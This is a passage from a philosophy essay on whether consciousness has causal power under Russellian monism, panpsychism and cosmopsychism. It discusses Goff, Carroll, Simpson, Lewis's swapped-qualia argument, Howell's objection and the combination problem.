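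Goff has the stronger argument about causation, because something can be a cause even if something else could have produced the same effect. When a letter appears on his laptop screen, the laptop's circuits put it there, even though a desktop computer in the next room could have done the same.

Carroll compares a purely physical world with one made of consciousness. A Russellian monist can object that matter in the physical world must also have some inner nature, so the comparison is between two inner natures, like comparing an iron table with a wooden one. Either table can hold up a cup, but it must be made of something to do so.

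Carroll has the stronger argument about explanation. The program explains why the computer printed 7, and learning that the chips are silicon adds nothing to that explanation. Similarly, saying that the electrons in her arm have simple experiences doesn't help explain why the woman with the headache reached for the tablets. Matter with a different inner nature but the same physical structure would have moved in the same way. In *What physicists get wrong about consciousness* (2021), Goff himself presents panpsychism as a philosophical interpretation of physics and not a competing scientific theory, so it doesn't predict any behaviour that physics doesn't.

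Goff can tell Carroll that in a world made of consciousness, experience helps to cause what people say about their experiences, which an epiphenomenalist must deny. But people would say the same things whatever the inner nature of their matter, so their reports give no reason to prefer panpsychism.

Goff also takes seriously a second version of panpsychism, in which whole brains have causal powers that nobody could predict from their particles. A superintelligence that knew the state of every particle in his brain and used only the Core Theory, Carroll's name for the known physics of everyday conditions, would then wrongly predict where some of those particles would go next. Goff says this wouldn't change the Core Theory, which would still correctly describe the powers that particles have by themselves. He considers it an open question whether brains have such powers, partly because a single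 pixel of a brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons.

It may well be an open question, but Carroll is right that the second version conflicts with the theory, which also covers electrons inside brains. Interactionism has the same problem, which the first version was supposed to avoid.

### A mind for the whole cosmos

Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, gives Carroll a different reply. Cosmopsychists attribute a mind to the universe as a whole, and Simpson argues that such a mind needn't change any physical law or violate causal closure. He asks what Carroll takes a law of physics to be, and thinks that each of the main answers brings back some kind of mind:

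1. Laws govern what happens. Some of the numbers in them have to be set very precisely for life to be possible, which Simpson thinks points to a divine lawmaker.
2. Laws only summarise what happens. People then have to choose between possible summaries, and their standards of simplicity may be merely human, so the laws depend on human minds.
3. Laws express the powers of things. A power is directed towards a result, as fragility is directed towards breaking, so nature contains something like purposes.

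Simpson prefers the third answer. He combines it with Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions and the wave function determines how they move. He takes the wave function to represent a power of the whole cosmos to coordinate the movements of its particles. He thinks the cosmos is more like a conscious organism than a machine because it seems to be directed towards life and complexity.

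Carroll has more options than Simpson offers him. Choosing the simplest description of how the planets move doesn't make their movements depend on our minds. A thing can also have a power without having desires, as a glass can be fragile without wanting to break. Simpson does describe how mind could be fundamental while every particle obeys the known laws. But the particles would follow the same equation if the power behind it were mindless, so Carroll can repeat his objection that mind doesn't help explain what they do.

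### Swapping the inner natures

David Lewis, who thought that Mary gains only abilities, also gave an argument that casts doubt on any special causal role for felt qualities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it using Vegemite, a salty Australian yeast spread. Let V₁ and V₂ be two ways that Vegemite might taste, and let P be the physical state that tasting it produces. In one possible world, a law L₁ connects V₁ with P, and in another, a different law L₂ connects V₂ with P. The two worlds are physically identical, so it makes no physical difference whether Vegemite tastes like V₁ or V₂. Lewis thought this would be so even if the taste broke the laws of physics by producing P. Because he assumed that epiphenomenalism was false, he took the argument as a reason to deny that tasting Vegemite gives anyone a special, non-physical kind of information.

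In 1993 the philosopher Denis Robinson extended the argument to the particles of physics. Suppose that a quark, one of the particles inside protons and neutrons, could have either of two inner natures. With suitable laws for each, quarks would stand in the same relations to everything else whichever nature they had. By Lewis's reasoning, it makes no difference to physics which nature they have, so the inner natures of all basic particles do nothing. To avoid this conclusion, one has to deny that quarks have inner natures, find a relevant difference between quarks and Vegemite, or reject Lewis's argument.

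Rejecting the argument seems best, because it shows only that something else could have had the same effects under different laws, not that the actual cause has no effects. An audience hears the lead actor even if an understudy could have given an identical performance. In *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, Torin Alter and Sam Coleman defend Russellian monism along these lines, arguing that the actual inner nature underlying negative charge has effects even if a different one could have been its basis. Most causes depend on the laws in this way, as when striking a match lights it only because the laws of chemistry are as they are.

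Howell objects that even if inner natures are causes, they don't have their effects because of how they feel. Suppose that in one world the feeling of redness is the basis of negative charge. In a second world, with different laws, the feeling of greenness is the basis of negative charge, and redness is the basis of some other physical property. Redness feels the same in both worlds but has different effects. In a third world, particles with either feeling behave exactly alike. What these particles share can't be how they feel, so Howell concludes that something else about them is responsible for what they do. On this view, how an inner nature feels is as irrelevant to its effects as the meaning of a soprano's word is to whether her voice breaks a glass.

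The third world doesn't quite prove this. Its laws might simply say that things with redness repel one another, and that things with greenness do too. A particle there could repel its neighbour because it has redness, even though greenness would have had the same effect. But "because it felt red" would be a poor explanation of why the particle moved, much as "because it was scarlet" was a poor explanation of why Sophie the pigeon pecked. Howell's example is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that feelings explain what happens than to the claim that they cause it.

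A Russellian monist could instead deny that the swap is possible. On Mørch's view, for example, pain makes creatures try to avoid it because of how it feels, so it couldn't have attracted them under different laws. This would give feelings the right sort of role. But this kind of view is much easier to believe about pain than about charge. Nobody has suggested a feeling that would, by its nature, make two electrons repel each other with a force that falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles.

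### From particles to a headache

Even if the inner natures of particles cause everything that physics describes, it doesn't follow that a headache causes anything. William Robinson points out that no felt quality is always present in people's experience. An electron in the woman's brain has the same charge before, during and after her headache. If its charge is a feeling, that feeling is always there, so it can't be the ache, which comes and goes. Robinson therefore doubts that Russellian monism gives our sensations any more of a causal role than epiphenomenalism does.

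The natural answer is that the ache consists of many tiny natures arranged in a certain way. It is difficult to explain how these could add up to a person's experience, and philosophers call this difficulty the combination problem.

If the ache is nothing over and above these natures and their arrangement, it can help cause what they cause. A cricket ball breaks a window even though its atoms, acting together, are enough to break it, because the ball is just those atoms together. But it is hard to see how an experience could be nothing more than its parts in this way. William James argued in 1890 that any group of minds could exist without forming a further mind. A hundred people might each feel a slight twinge without anyone feeling all the twinges as one terrible pain. Similarly, if particles have tiny experiences, they could apparently exist in exactly the same arrangement without the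 woman's headache. Physicalists face much the same difficulty when they say that the headache is nothing over and above her brain activity.

Some Russellian monists reply that introspection may miss the parts of an experience. A taste can seem simple even though it is a mixture of sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury. This makes it easier to believe that a headache has unnoticed parts. But the parts of a taste are themselves tastes that the same person can have, and the example doesn't explain how the experiences of billions of particles could become that person's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers consider the problem serious and unsolved.

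Others propose that the particles' inner natures cause the headache, according to a law of nature. The headache is then something new, and it no longer has to be the sum of its parts. But its causal role is in doubt again, because the particles, with their inner natures, are already enough to move the woman's hand. The exclusion argument therefore applies to the headache as it does to the property dualist's pain. A Russellian monist could give the headache an effect of its own only by letting it change what the particles do, as in Goff's second version.

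Cosmopsychists face the combination problem in reverse, because they need to explain how one enormous mind could contain the separate minds of people and animals. Simpson suggests that the cosmos may contain smaller organising principles, each unifying a single living thing, but he leaves the details for later work. Without those details, his theory gives the mind of the cosmos, but not yet the woman's headache, a part in moving her hand.
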